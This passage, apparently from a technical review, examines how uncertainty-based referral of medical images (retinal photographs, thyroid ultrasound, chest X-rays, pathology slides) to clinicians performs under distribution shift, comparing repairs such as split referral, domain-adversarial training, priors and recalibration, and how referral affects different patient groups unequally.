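A hospital may get more value from 733 labelled photographs by using them to test referral. If half were referred, a single network with the error rates above would make about 45 errors on the remaining 366 or so, compared with about 15 on the same number of American photographs. The hospital would easily notice a difference that large before using the system on patients.

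### Limits of the benchmark

RETINA includes only one change of country, and its two collections differ in many ways at once. Its results therefore show that referral failed on these Indian photographs, but they can't be used to estimate how often it would fail at a new hospital. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues (2026) used 32 collections with more than 242,000 photographs, covering glaucoma and macular degeneration as well as diabetic retinopathy. They too found that no uncertainty method was best across diseases and models, so RETINA's mixed rankings aren't just a result of its small range of data.

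The networks are also old, since ResNet-50 was already a standard design in 2021. Newer retinal models learn from far larger collections of photographs before they are trained to diagnose a disease, but this has not removed the problem. In *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, a model built on one of these newer networks missed 616 diseased cases in a second collection, and referring the most uncertain fifth of the photographs still left 519 of them undetected.

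RETINA's two classes make the task easier than real screening. If a network classifies proliferative disease as moderate disease, the diagnosis counts as correct, although the patient needs an examination much sooner than that grade implies. Finer grading can also change the results of referral. On the Finnish hospital photographs, Jaskari and colleagues found that entropy was a useful referral score for two classes but not for all five grades. Toure and Stephens keep four grades in their later test, merging only the two most severe because both need urgent referral.

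Band and colleagues acknowledge that some of the grades are wrong, so some of the model's confident errors may be correct readings. Wrong grades matter most at high referral rates, where few errors should remain. Having several ophthalmologists regrade the images with confident errors would show how many of those errors were real.

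## Later tests with other diseases and newer models

RETINA tested an older type of network on one disease. Several studies from 2026 ran similar tests on pretrained models and on other organs. Most also found that referral removes many errors on familiar images. Under distribution shift, the results ranged from useful to worse than random referral.

### A pretrained retinal model

RETFound is a large network that learned general features of the retina from unlabelled photographs. *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* keeps RETFound fixed and trains only a small last layer to detect retinopathy at grade 2 or above. The study compares several last layers, including an ordinary one, a variational Bayesian one and one modelled on SNGP. It uses photographs from APTOS and from DDR, a larger public collection. The results in the table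 are for using predictive entropy to choose which fifth of the photographs to refer.

| Last layer | Trained on | Tested on | Diseased photographs missed: before → after referral | False alarms: before → after referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNGP-style | APTOS | APTOS | 3 → 0 (of 154) | 30 → 14 |
| Variational | DDR | DDR | 129 → 72 (of 844) | 307 → 194 |
| SNGP-style | APTOS | DDR | 616 → 519 (of 844) | 137 → 59 |

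Only the last row tests a distribution shift, and there referral was worse than chance at finding missed disease. A random fifth of the photographs would have included about 123 of the 616 missed cases, but the most uncertain fifth included only 97, though it also included more than half of the false alarms. The study tested only the SNGP-style layer on the shift from APTOS to DDR, so another last layer might have done better.

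The zero in the first row doesn't show that referral is better, because lowering the cut on the probability to 0.2 without any referral also left no diseased photograph undetected. The workload would be almost the same too. An ophthalmologist would see 221 flagged patients with the lower cut, and 216 with referral (73 uncertain cases and 143 flagged ones). The figures also come from validation images, so they probably overstate the performance of the last layers, which the study selected for their sensitivity.

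### Thyroid nodules with fixed thresholds

In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026), Sadib, Mukit and colleagues set their thresholds on one collection of images and applied them unchanged to another, as a hospital might with a finished product. Most benchmark studies do not test thresholds this way.

Their ensemble of five networks estimates the probability that a thyroid nodule is malignant. An image goes to a radiologist if the networks disagree too much, as measured by mutual information, or if their average probability falls in a middle range. For the other images, the system recommends for or against a needle biopsy. The researchers developed it on TN5000, a collection of 5,000 images of which 71% show cancer, and then tested it on 614 images from TN3K, of which 38% show cancer. AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.79, and the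 average calibration error rose from 0.01 to 0.19.

The next table compares the same referral policy on both collections. The error rates were calculated from the reported counts, using a probability of 0.5 as the cutoff between benign and malignant.

| | TN5000 | TN3K |
|---|---|---|
| Images referred to a radiologist | 31% | 63% |
| Cancers given a recommendation against biopsy | 14 of 3,574 | 0 of 236 |
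| Share of biopsy recommendations that were for cancers | 95% | 62% |
| Error rate without referral | 11% | 33% |
| Error rate on retained images | 5% | 37% |

The system referred twice as large a share of the images on TN3K as on TN5000, but its error rate on the images it retained was more than seven times as high. That rate was also slightly higher than the TN3K error rate without any referral. For their main external test, Sadib and colleagues chose a stricter policy, which referred 84% of the images and lowered the error rate on the rest to 22%.

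However, referral did protect patients with cancer. The ensemble alone would have called 42 of the 236 cancers benign, but the system referred all 42 to a radiologist. The trade-off was that the system recommended against biopsy for only six people and recommended it for 83 people with benign nodules. Lower cancer prevalence explains some of these unnecessary recommendations. On its own, it would have reduced the share of biopsy recommendations that were for cancers from 95% to about 83%.

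Mutual information was also a poor choice of score. On TN5000, its AUGRC was 3.0%, compared with 2.3% for a simple score from the ensemble's averaged probability. In the RETFound study, mutual information left 83 cases of disease missed on DDR, compared with 72 for predictive entropy. Toure and Stephens had found the opposite with four grades of retinopathy.

The two thyroid collections differ in their patients and in how they mark nodules. TN5000 uses boxes and TN3K uses outlines, and the researchers cropped the images accordingly, so some of the decline may come from the cropping. A hospital would also have to locate each nodule first, which could add errors.

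### Unfamiliar scanners and changed resolution

A deep ensemble's networks differ mainly in their random starting points, so their disagreement may reveal little about a change of hospital. Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, try to make the disagreement more relevant to such changes. One network trains on all the images in each batch, while the others train only on the highest-loss images, with shares as small as half the batch. These images may belong to groups that are rare in the training data, so a network that concentrates on them is a rough substitute for one trained where those groups are more common.

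"Credal" means that the ensemble expresses its prediction as a range of probabilities instead of an average. With two possible diagnoses, the uncertainty score is the width of this range. Image B from the earlier example, with probabilities from 0.05 to 0.95, would score 0.9, and Image A would score 0.

The researchers tested the method on Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node slides from breast cancer patients. The networks learned to recognise tumours in slides from three Dutch centres that used one make of scanner. The test slides came from two other centres with different scanners. Averaged over all referral rates, the method was more accurate on the retained images than an ordinary deep ensemble, and it remained so after correcting for accuracy without referral. But an earlier credal method, which also emphasised hard images in training, became less accurate as the referral rate rose.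 The test set has 255,968 small images, but the whole collection has only 50 slides, so the result depends on far fewer patients than images.

*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* covers images of the digestive tract and the larynx. When the resolution of the digestive-tract images changed, keeping only the most confident 25% of predictions raised accuracy from 68% to 85%. Specificity among these was 98.5%, but sensitivity was only 61%, so the model still missed about four in ten of the abnormal cases it decided alone. With a random split and no change in resolution, the most confident 25% contained no errors.

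### Chest X-rays and models that give only probabilities

A hospital that buys a finished model often can't retrain it or see its weights, so it can't use variational inference or build an ensemble from it. In *SpatialUQ*, Mahbub, Biswas and colleagues (2026) propose a score that needs only the model's output probabilities. The model processes the whole X-ray, then five enlarged crops, one for each quarter and one for the centre. The score uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far the average prediction for the crops is from the prediction for the whole image. If the whole image gives pneumonia a probability of 0.9 and the crops average 0.8, the divergence is 0.01 nats. If the crops average 0.3, it is 0.21 nats.

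The researchers trained a network to detect 14 findings on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested it on other NIH images and on two outside collections, CheXpert and VinBigData. The table shows how well each score detected failures, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The combined score adds entropy and two other measures to SpatialUQ, and it needs some labelled images to set its weights.

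| Test images | SpatialUQ | MC dropout | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.784 | 0.664 | 0.832 |
| CheXpert | 0.708 | 0.599 | 0.733 |
| VinBigData | 0.614 | 0.764 | 0.750 |

SpatialUQ beat MC dropout on the first two collections but did clearly worse on the third. On CheXpert, referring the most uncertain 20% raised AUC from 0.686 to 0.748, so referral can still help after a change of hospital. *Benchmarking Uncertainty and its Disentanglement in Multi-label Chest X-Ray Classification* (2026) compared 13 other methods and, according to Mahbub and colleagues, also found that none was best everywhere.

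Entropy scored 0.177 on the NIH images, far below random guessing, which means that the worst predictions tended to have low entropy. A clinic that referred the X-rays with the highest entropy would have kept many of the failures, even without a distribution shift. The researchers attribute this to over-confidence, caused by giving extra weight to rare findings during training. Entropy still helps the combined score because that score's weights can reverse its direction.

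SpatialUQ's performance also varied by disease. It was very good for pneumonia (0.979) but worse than guessing for nodules (0.368), probably because a small nodule appears in only one or two of the crops, so the predictions for the crops differ from the prediction for the whole image even when the model is right.

The researchers suggest checking the score on a small labelled sample before using it at a new hospital. The score's correlation with the size of the model's errors was 0.52 on NIH, 0.30 on CheXpert and 0.03 on VinBigData, and they treat a value below about 0.15 as a warning. The check is easy and sensible, but the 0.15 limit needs testing on datasets the researchers didn't use to choose it.

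### Vision-language models that answer in words

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes an answer, such as "no pneumothorax". Many products built on these models return only this text, so a clinic has no probabilities from which to calculate entropy.

One solution is to ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers vary. Discrete semantic entropy groups answers with the same meaning and calculates the entropy of the group sizes. If eight of ten answers mean "pneumonia" and two mean "normal", the entropy is 0.50 nats. If all ten agree, it is zero, even if they are all wrong. In *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* (2026), withholding answers with an entropy above 0.3 raised accuracy from 51.7% to 76.3% for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and from 54.8% to 63.8% for GPT-4.1. Both models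 answered fewer questions, and almost a quarter of GPT-4o's remaining answers were still wrong.

If the product reveals the probabilities of individual words, a clinic can estimate the model's confidence by comparing those of "yes" and "no". Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Medical Vision–Language Models on Chest Radiographs*, tested this with three models that were asked about six findings on X-rays from three institutions. This confidence measure separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUC of 0.80 for MedGemma and 0.74 for CheXagent, but did no better than chance for LLaVA-Med.

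For products that return only words, the researchers estimated how often each type of answer is right at a particular hospital. A radiologist might label 200 of the model's answers there, and the hospital would then calculate a separate rate for, say, "pneumothorax present" and "pneumothorax absent". Since some types of answer are rare, the best methods included one that combines the local count with a prior:

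estimated rate = (correct local answers + α) / (all local answers + α + β)

The numbers α and β summarise how the rates vary between types of answer, mostly at other hospitals. With α = 8 and β = 2, a type of answer that was right 3 times out of 10 locally would have an estimated rate of 11/20, or 55%.

Local labels were necessary. In one case, a model was expected to agree with the reference labels 97.0% of the time, based on results at the other institutions, but it agreed only 60.2% of the time. Prevalence probably accounts for much of this gap. At two of the institutions, each finding was present in at most 10% of the labelled images, so a model could score well by nearly always answering "absent". At the Spanish hospital, for example, MedGemma reported no findings in 21,862 answers.

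LLaVA-Med's answers also depended on how the question was worded. It never reported a finding in 60,070 answers when asked for a written report, but always said yes when asked a yes-or-no question about each finding. Asking the same question repeatedly would not have revealed the problem, because the answers to each type of question were perfectly consistent.

Yu and colleagues did not test referral, and their method only partly suits it. If "pneumothorax absent" answers are unreliable, a hospital could send all of them to a radiologist, but it couldn't pick out the individual answers that are doubtful. The method's estimates are also uncertain, as intervals meant to contain the true count 95% of the time did so 87% of the time, and only 78% at the institution with the sickest patients. The reference labels came from software that extracts them from radiology reports, and they agreed only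 moderately with a human reader.

LLaVA-Med can do much better after further training on a specific task. In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, a fine-tuned version classified 966 of 1,000 brain scans correctly. The referral rule was very efficient, since 12 of the 18 predictions it withheld were wrong, but it missed the other 22 errors. The test images also came from the same collection as the training images.

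### Comparing the results

Four of these studies report enough data to calculate the share of the model's errors that were referred to a clinician. If cases were referred at random, this would on average equal the share of all cases referred.

| Test | Shift | Cases referred | All errors caught | Missed disease caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid, TN5000 | None | 31% | 71% | 92% |
| Thyroid, TN3K | New collection | 63% | 59% | 100% |
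| RETFound, APTOS | None | 20% | 58% | 100% |
| RETFound, DDR | None | 20% | 39% | 44% |
| RETFound, APTOS to DDR | New collection | 20% | 23% | 16% |
| Digestive-tract endoscopy | Resolution | 75% | 88% | about 85% |
| Brain tumours | None | 1.8% | 35% | – |

Referral always did much better than chance when there was no distribution shift, but its overall advantage was small or absent when there was one. The two models tested on a new image collection failed in opposite ways. The thyroid model called 58% of the TN3K images malignant when 38% were, and its remaining errors were all false alarms. The RETFound model flagged only 19% of the DDR photographs when 45% showed referable disease, and most of its remaining errors were missed cases. The RETFound model's failure is more dangerous, even though the thyroid model had worse overall error figures.

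RETINA's networks had a higher AUC on the Indian photographs than on the American ones, even where referral then failed. The problem is easier to notice with these two models because their AUC fell sharply before any referral, to 0.79 for the thyroid model and 0.58 for the RETFound model. A hospital that tested either one on its own labelled images would have had good reason not to use it.

The other studies don't fit into the table. SpatialUQ counts the worst quarter of predictions in each collection as failures, so its figures can't show whether the model made more errors after the shift. Wang and colleagues average accuracy over all referral rates. The results therefore can't show whether a new scanner harms referral less than a new hospital or a different mix of patients does. Counts of missed disease and false alarms at a few fixed referral rates would make such studies much easier to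 compare.

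## Why confident errors survive under shift, and attempts to repair referral

On new images, the thyroid and RETFound models were confident about the errors that remained after referral. *Rescuing referral failures during automated diagnosis of domain-shifted medical images* (Srivastava, Patel and colleagues, 2023) examined individual predictions to find the cause, using networks trained on EyePACS and tested on APTOS, the same change of country as in RETINA.

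### Where the confident errors lie

Just before a network gives a probability, it calculates a number called the logit. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, positive values mean "diseased" and negative values mean "healthy". Entropy depends only on how far the logit is from 0, so referring the most uncertain photographs means referring those with logits in a band around 0. This works if the photographs the network misclassifies are inside that band.

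On APTOS, many errors had logits that were not close to 0. The logits of healthy eyes had a long tail that extended far into the diseased side, and some of these false positives had logits further from 0 than those of any correctly cleared eye. The logits of diseased eyes that the model missed were mostly close to 0. The table illustrates this with invented numbers and lists the photographs in the order a clinic would refer them.

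| Photograph | True state | Logit | Probability of disease | Model's diagnosis | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diseased | −0.3 | 0.43 | Healthy (wrong) | 0.68 |
| 2 | Healthy | −0.5 | 0.38 | Healthy | 0.66 |
| 3 | Diseased | 1.0 | 0.73 | Diseased | 0.58 |
| 4 | Healthy | −1.5 | 0.18 | Healthy | 0.47 |
| 5 | Healthy | −2.0 | 0.12 | Healthy | 0.37 |
| 6 | Diseased | 3.0 | 0.95 | Diseased | 0.19 |
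| 7 | Healthy | 3.5 | 0.97 | Diseased (wrong) | 0.13 |
| 8 | Diseased | 4.0 | 0.98 | Diseased | 0.09 |

Without referral, the AUC is 0.81 and the accuracy is 75%. Referring the first four photographs lowers the AUC to 0.75 and leaves the accuracy unchanged. Referring Photograph 5 as well removes the last healthy eye the model classified correctly and lowers the AUC to 0.50 and the accuracy to 67%. Photograph 7 would be one of the last two to reach a clinician.

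This makes missed disease a less likely explanation for what happened to RETINA's single network at 70% referral. An accuracy of 85% with an AUC near 50% is equally consistent with the network diagnosing nearly all of the 879 retained photographs as diseased, which is possible because APTOS has about 1,200 diseased photographs. If so, the failure is less dangerous than it looks, because a false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment. But whether the errors are mostly false alarms or missed disease depends on the pair of sources, since most of the RETFound model's retained errors on DDR were missed disease.

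A simulation by Srivastava and colleagues shows how a change of source can move the logits. Each case has two features. Feature 1 separates the two classes, averaging 0 in the first and 5 in the second. Feature 2 is unrelated to the class but averages 0 in the training source and 5 in the new one. Because the features have a correlation of 0.4 within each group, a classifier fitted only to the training source also gives some weight to Feature 2.

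With the ideal boundary for the training source, typical cases of the two classes have logits of about −14.9 and 14.9. In the new source, the change in Feature 2 lowers every logit by 11.9, so the typical values become −26.8 and 3.0. A case exactly halfway between the classes now has a logit of −11.9, so the model is nearly certain that it belongs to the first class. A clinic would refer a typical case of the second class before this halfway case, because the model is less confident about the typical one. The problem doesn't show up in AUC, which stays the same when every logit moves by the same amount.

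### Strong pretraining and dropout did not prevent the failure

One response is to train the network with REMEDIS, a method for medical images designed to improve performance on images from new sources. In Srivastava and colleagues' version, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) first learns to classify everyday photographs, then learns from unlabelled EyePACS and APTOS photographs, and finally from the EyePACS diagnoses.

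They summarised each model by its average AUC on the retained photographs over referral rates from 0% to 95%. (They call this average AURC, but it isn't the area under the risk–coverage curve, and higher is better.) If referral works, the average should be above the AUC without referral:

- An ordinary ResNet-50 had an AUC of 0.94 without referral and an average of 0.86.
- A ResNet-50 with MC dropout had 0.96 without referral and also averaged 0.86. Its AUC began to fall steeply at referral rates above 10%.
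- REMEDIS had 0.95 without referral and averaged only 0.82.

Combining REMEDIS with MC dropout didn't help either, and the AUC again fell sharply at high referral rates. On EyePACS itself, referral raised the ordinary network's AUC from 0.87 to an average of 0.91.

These averages include referral rates too high for any clinic to sustain. The ordinary network's AUC was still 0.91 after half of the APTOS photographs were referred, and most of the fall came after about 60% were referred. Its accuracy rose from 0.86 to an average of 0.90, so referral did remove some errors.

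The second stage of REMEDIS may have made matters worse. It uses contrastive learning, which makes two altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and trains the network to produce similar features for copies of the same photograph and different features for different photographs. This training doesn't identify which differences matter for a diagnosis, so the network can easily tell photographs apart by their contrast and resolution, which vary between cameras.

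Srivastava and colleagues found that the features separated the two collections more than they separated healthy from diseased eyes. A simple classifier using only the two main directions of variation in the features correctly identified which collection a photograph came from 63% of the time before contrastive learning and 74% after. But this increase can't be the root of the problem, because a transformer that skipped the contrastive stage failed too.

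### Why a more exact Bayesian network can be less robust

MC dropout is a crude approximation to a Bayesian network, but a better approximation can cope worse with shift, as Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) show in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a very slow method whose samples come much closer to the true posterior. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, an HMC network was more than five percentage points more accurate than a single network, but on heavily pixelated versions of the same images, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the single network.

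#### The constant-pixel case

Their explanation starts with pixels that never change. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the corners are always black, so the corner pixels have a value of 0 in every training image. Let w be the weight that connects one of these pixels to a neuron, and v all the other weights. The network always multiplies w by 0, so the likelihood doesn't depend on it. If the prior treats w as independent of the other weights, Bayes' theorem gives

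p(v, w | D) ∝ p(D | v) p(v) p(w)

The last factor is the prior for w. The network learns nothing about this weight, however many digits it is trained on, so each sampled network has a random value for it.

This is harmless while the corner stays black. Suppose the prior has a standard deviation of 0.1, as in the MNIST experiments, and a new image has 100 corner pixels with a value of 1 instead of 0. Each sampled network then adds 100 random weights to the neuron's input. Their sum has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √100 = 1, which could easily swamp the signal from the digit.

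A single network trained with weight decay has the same prior but uses only the peak of the posterior. For w, the peak is at 0, because weight decay pushes w towards 0 and no training image pushes it back, so the 100 bright pixels add nothing. Without weight decay, w would keep its starting value, which is normally small.

This can also happen with pixels that aren't black. If two neighbouring pixels always have the same value in training, the training images determine only the sum of their weights, and the difference between the weights keeps its prior spread. Noise that makes the two pixels differ then brings that random difference into the prediction. The problem affects any weighted sum of inputs that stays constant in training. Convolutional layers reuse the same weights across the image, so a black corner alone doesn't cause the problem, but patterns that are constant across all small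 patches do.

Izmailov and colleagues compared three fully connected networks on altered MNIST digits:

| Test images | Single network | Mean-field inference | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Random noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Changed brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Added stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |

Mean-field inference is protected because of its main flaw, which is that it can't represent how weights vary together. It therefore can't reproduce the prior spread of most combinations of weights, although it can do so for the weights attached to a single constant pixel. Deep ensembles, SWAG and MC dropout largely avoid the problem because they are built from networks trained towards a peak of the posterior.

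For that reason, the theory doesn't explain the failure on APTOS, where a single network and MC dropout both made confident errors. Izmailov and colleagues also didn't test referral. Random weights should make the sampled networks disagree, which raises the epistemic uncertainty and could send the affected images to a clinician. This protection is incomplete when there are few samples. If five networks each confidently chose one of two diagnoses at random, all five would agree on one image in 16.

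The result is still a warning for hospitals with little data. With only 50 training digits, many patterns are constant by chance, and the HMC network was 53% accurate, compared with 66% for the single network. With 1,000 digits, the two networks were equally accurate.

#### Priors designed for shift

Izmailov and colleagues propose two priors for the first layer of the network. The first, EmpCov, replaces the usual Gaussian prior with

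p(w) = N(0, αΣ + εI)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small constant. In a direction where the training images vary a lot, the weights can vary a lot too. In a direction where they never vary, Σ contributes nothing and the variance is only ε. With ε = 0.0001, the random input from the 100 corner pixels would have a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1.

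For a convolutional network on noisy MNIST digits, EmpCov raised accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3%. It made little difference on brighter or foggy images, because brightness and fog add roughly the same amount, c, to every pixel. This changes the output of a convolutional filter by c times the sum of its weights, so the second prior pulls that sum towards 0. This prior greatly improved accuracy on bright and foggy images but not on noisy ones.

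Neither prior needs images from the new source, but each mainly corrects for the type of shift it was designed for. Izmailov and colleagues also tried EmpCov on a different shift, in which ten pixels indicated the correct digit in training but not in the test. Accuracy fell from 90.8% to 87.0% in a fully connected network and barely changed in a convolutional one. The ten pixels varied a lot in training, so the prior allowed them large weights. A scanner label that appeared mainly on images of sick patients could cause the same problem. The researchers did not test medical images, and because HMC is so slow, most of their experiments used only small networks.

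Function-space inference, which puts its prior on the network's predictions, is more practical at the size of a retinal network. When Rudner and colleagues tested it on the shift from EyePACS to APTOS, only MC dropout did better. That result isn't very reassuring, given MC dropout's referral curve on the same shift.

### Repairs tested on retinal photographs and chest X-rays

The second half of Srivastava and colleagues' paper compares ten versions of the same vision transformer. The retinal models were trained on diagnoses from EyePACS and tested on APTOS. The chest X-ray models were trained on CheXpert and tested on the NIH collection, for five findings such as fluid around the lungs. No version used diagnoses from the new source, but some used its images.

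Each pair of figures in the table gives performance without referral and then the average over referral rates, in percent.

| Version | Use of unlabelled images from the new source | Retina, AUC | Retina, accuracy | X-rays, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | None | 95.1 → 86.8 | 87.8 → 91.7 | 82.3 → 83.6 |
| MC dropout | None | 96.1 → 87.0 | 89.1 → 93.0 | 82.8 → 82.7 |
| One-sided prediction | None | 94.9 → 80.5 | 85.1 → 89.1 | 82.0 → 80.4 |
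| Contrastive pretraining | Training | 94.7 → 82.7 | 88.6 → 90.4 | 83.0 → 82.5 |
| Masked images (SimMIM) | Training | 95.6 → 85.8 | 88.9 → 92.4 | 82.4 → 82.3 |
| Masked images (MAE) | Training | 95.1 → 87.9 | 88.3 → 92.1 | 80.5 → 78.0 |
| Importance weighting | Training | 94.6 → 85.1 | 88.5 → 91.5 | 81.2 → 82.2 |
| Split referral | Setting thresholds | 95.1 → 96.4 | 87.8 → 94.4 | 82.3 → 88.0 |
| Domain-adversarial training | Training | 94.9 → 97.9 | 88.7 → 96.0 | 82.4 → 88.2 |
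| Domain-adversarial training with importance weighting | Training | 94.8 → 90.7 | 88.8 → 93.0 | 81.0 → 81.7 |

Without referral, the ten versions performed almost identically on the retinal task. Only split referral and domain-adversarial training had referral curves that kept rising on both tasks.

Masked-image pretraining hides parts of each image and trains the network to fill them in. Its average AUC was lower than the ordinary transformer's on the X-rays and within about a point of it on the retinal images. The method should suit retinal disease, because it encourages the network to learn fine local detail, such as damage to small vessels, instead of the overall look of a photograph. One-sided prediction, which trains a separate classifier for each diagnosis and refers a case if none of them is confident, did worse than leaving the system unchanged.

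#### Split referral

Split referral keeps the trained network and changes only how cases are chosen for referral. It ranks the "healthy" and "diseased" diagnoses separately and refers the same share of each. The group had already introduced it for retinal photographs in a workshop paper, *Avoiding Catastrophic Referral Failures In Medical Images Under Domain Shift*, so the X-ray experiment was a test on a shift for which it wasn't developed. It raised the average AUC by more than four points on the X-rays too.

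Srivastava and colleagues prove that under split referral, accuracy must rise with the referral rate if photographs with a higher predicted probability of disease show disease more often, even if the probabilities themselves are badly wrong. The most confident "healthy" diagnoses are then the most reliable of the "healthy" ones, and the same is true of the "diseased" ones. Because split referral keeps the ratio of the two fixed, referring the least confident cases of each raises total accuracy. The condition fails if the network gives some diseased eyes the lowest probabilities of all, and split referral would then refer those eyes last.

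Higher accuracy doesn't always mean safer screening, though. Suppose a network diagnoses 600 photographs as healthy, of which 60 show disease, and 400 as diseased, of which 80 are false alarms. Its accuracy is 86%. Suppose also that a shift has made nearly all of the "diseased" diagnoses more confident than the "healthy" ones, as on APTOS, and the clinic refers 500 photographs:

| | Ordinary referral | Split referral |
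|---|---|---|
| "Healthy" diagnoses retained | 100 | 300 |
| Missed disease among them | 0 | 12 |
| "Diseased" diagnoses retained | 400 | 200 |
| False alarms among them | 80 | 32 |
| Accuracy on retained photographs | 84% | 91% |

In this invented example, split referral improves accuracy compared with no referral, and ordinary referral reduces it. But split referral misses disease in 12 patients, while ordinary referral misses none. If a missed disease is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, ordinary referral is much better here. Srivastava and colleagues report only AUC and accuracy, so nobody knows how many cases split referral would miss on APTOS. A clinic should count the missed cases before adopting split referral.

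A clinic would also need a separate threshold for each diagnosis, set using recent photographs from the new source. The photographs wouldn't need to be labelled.

#### Domain-adversarial training

Domain-adversarial training goes further and changes the features. One part of the network learns to diagnose the labelled training images, while another learns to identify an image's source from the same features. Training adjusts these shared features to make diagnosis easier and identifying the source harder. In the two-feature simulation, the classifier learns to ignore Feature 2, and the logits from the new source return to the correct sides of the boundary.

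On APTOS, this also lowered the average calibration error from 0.104 to 0.039. But on the familiar EyePACS photographs, the average AUC fell from 93.1% to 90.0%. A hospital that used one model for both its old and new cameras would have to weigh the gains on images from the new cameras against the loss on images from the old ones.

The method needed 733 unlabelled retinal photographs and about 90,000 X-rays. It also needs access to the model's weights, which a hospital with a finished product may not have. The researchers trained a network for each new source and tested it only on other images from that source, so the results don't show what would happen at a third hospital. They also left out RETINA's severity shift, where the method could do harm. The features that distinguish severe from milder disease would also distinguish the new images from the old ones, and training would discourage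 the network from using those features.

The X-ray results varied by disease. For consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), split referral raised the average AUC from 75.0% to 86.4%, and domain-adversarial training raised it to 84.4%. For a collapsed lung area and an enlarged heart, ordinary referral had already mostly worked, and other methods did slightly better than either repair. Contrastive learning also largely avoided the failure on X-rays when it ran alongside the training on diagnoses, but this did not help on retinal images.

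#### Importance weighting

Importance weighting gives more influence to training images that resemble those from the new source. A second classifier estimates the probability g that a training image comes from the new source, and the image gets a weight of g/(1 − g). An image with g = 0.5 has a weight of 1, and one with g = 0.99 has a weight of 99. If the two sources look very different, a few unusual images can dominate training.

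That may be why the method failed in the main comparison. When Srivastava and colleagues lowered the learning rate, referral became much better on APTOS but much worse on EyePACS. A hospital probably could not choose the right learning rate without labelled local photographs.

### Recalibration with local cases

If the logits have moved, the simplest repair is to move them back, but some common recalibration methods don't do this. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number, which keeps their distances from 0 in the same order. For a single network with two diagnoses, a clinic that refers a fixed share of photographs will therefore refer exactly the same ones with or without temperature scaling. For use under shift, *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* recommends combining referral with a more robust ranking or a check for shift.

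Subtracting a constant from every logit does change the order of referral. Subtracting 1.7 from the eight logits in the first table lowers Photograph 7's from 3.5 to 1.8, so it is referred third, and after four referrals all the retained diagnoses are correct. But the constant has to be accurate. Subtracting 2.0 would put Photograph 1 at −2.3, and the clinic would retain a missed case of disease instead of a false alarm. Estimating the constant reliably requires some labelled photographs from the new source.

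*Role of calibration in uncertainty-based referral for deep learning* (2023) found a strong relationship between calibration and referral performance on familiar data, in a study of diabetic retinopathy that varied network design, uncertainty method and training-set size. Under shift, good calibration is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for referral to work. Split referral leaves the network's calibration error at 0.104 and still produces a rising curve.

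A few local labels can be enough for some tasks. *Silent Failure of Conformal Risk Certificates Under Imaging-Site Shift* (2026) covers models that outline blood vessels in retinal photographs from three public collections, taken with three different cameras. The study used one collection to set a threshold that was supposed to limit missed vessel pixels to 15% on average. On a harder collection, the model missed 27%, and the risk estimate for the unlabelled images did not reveal the increase.

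Recalibrating the probabilities without changing their order had no effect on the outlines. Importance weighting failed for the same reason as before, but more completely. A classifier could tell the collections apart almost perfectly, so the weights grew without limit and left no useful threshold. Setting a new threshold with as few as six labelled images from the new source restored the guarantee on both shifted collections.

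A guarantee for diagnosis would require more than six images. Each outlined photograph contains thousands of labelled pixels, but a photograph graded for retinopathy provides only one label, and even a model that makes no mistakes needs about 300 graded photographs for a 1% guarantee. The hospital would also have to label another sample whenever its equipment changed.

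## Unequal effects of referral on patient groups

Referral can fail for some patients within a single hospital even when it works well on average. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested referral on five datasets of photographs, text and chest X-rays. On all five, average accuracy on the cases not referred rose with the referral rate, but the worst-served group gained less than the others. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, referring half of the cases raised the worst-served group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%. When the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, the worst-served group's accuracy fell steadily as the referral rate rose.

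### The argument from margins

Jones and colleagues explain these results with the margin, which combines the model's confidence with whether it was right. The size of the margin is half the distance of the logit from 0. The margin is positive if the diagnosis is correct and negative if it is wrong. A clinic with a confidence threshold τ refers every case with a margin between −τ and τ, so the accuracy on the retained cases is

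A(τ) = P(margin ≥ τ) / [P(margin ≥ τ) + P(margin ≤ −τ)]

Suppose a hospital has 9,000 patients in Group A and 1,000 in Group B. The margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1.5 for Group A and −0.25 for Group B. With a threshold of 0.5, the hospital refers diagnoses that the model gives a probability below 0.73. With a threshold of 1, it refers those below 0.88.

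| | No referral | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral rate, Group A | 0% | 14% | 30% |
| Referral rate, Group B | 0% | 37% | 67% |
| Accuracy on retained cases, Group A | 93% | 97% | 99% |
| Accuracy on retained cases, Group B | 40% | 36% | 32% |
| Accuracy on retained cases, all patients | 88% | 93% | 96% |
| Unreferred errors, Group A | 601 | 205 | 56 |
| Unreferred errors, Group B | 599 | 401 | 227 |

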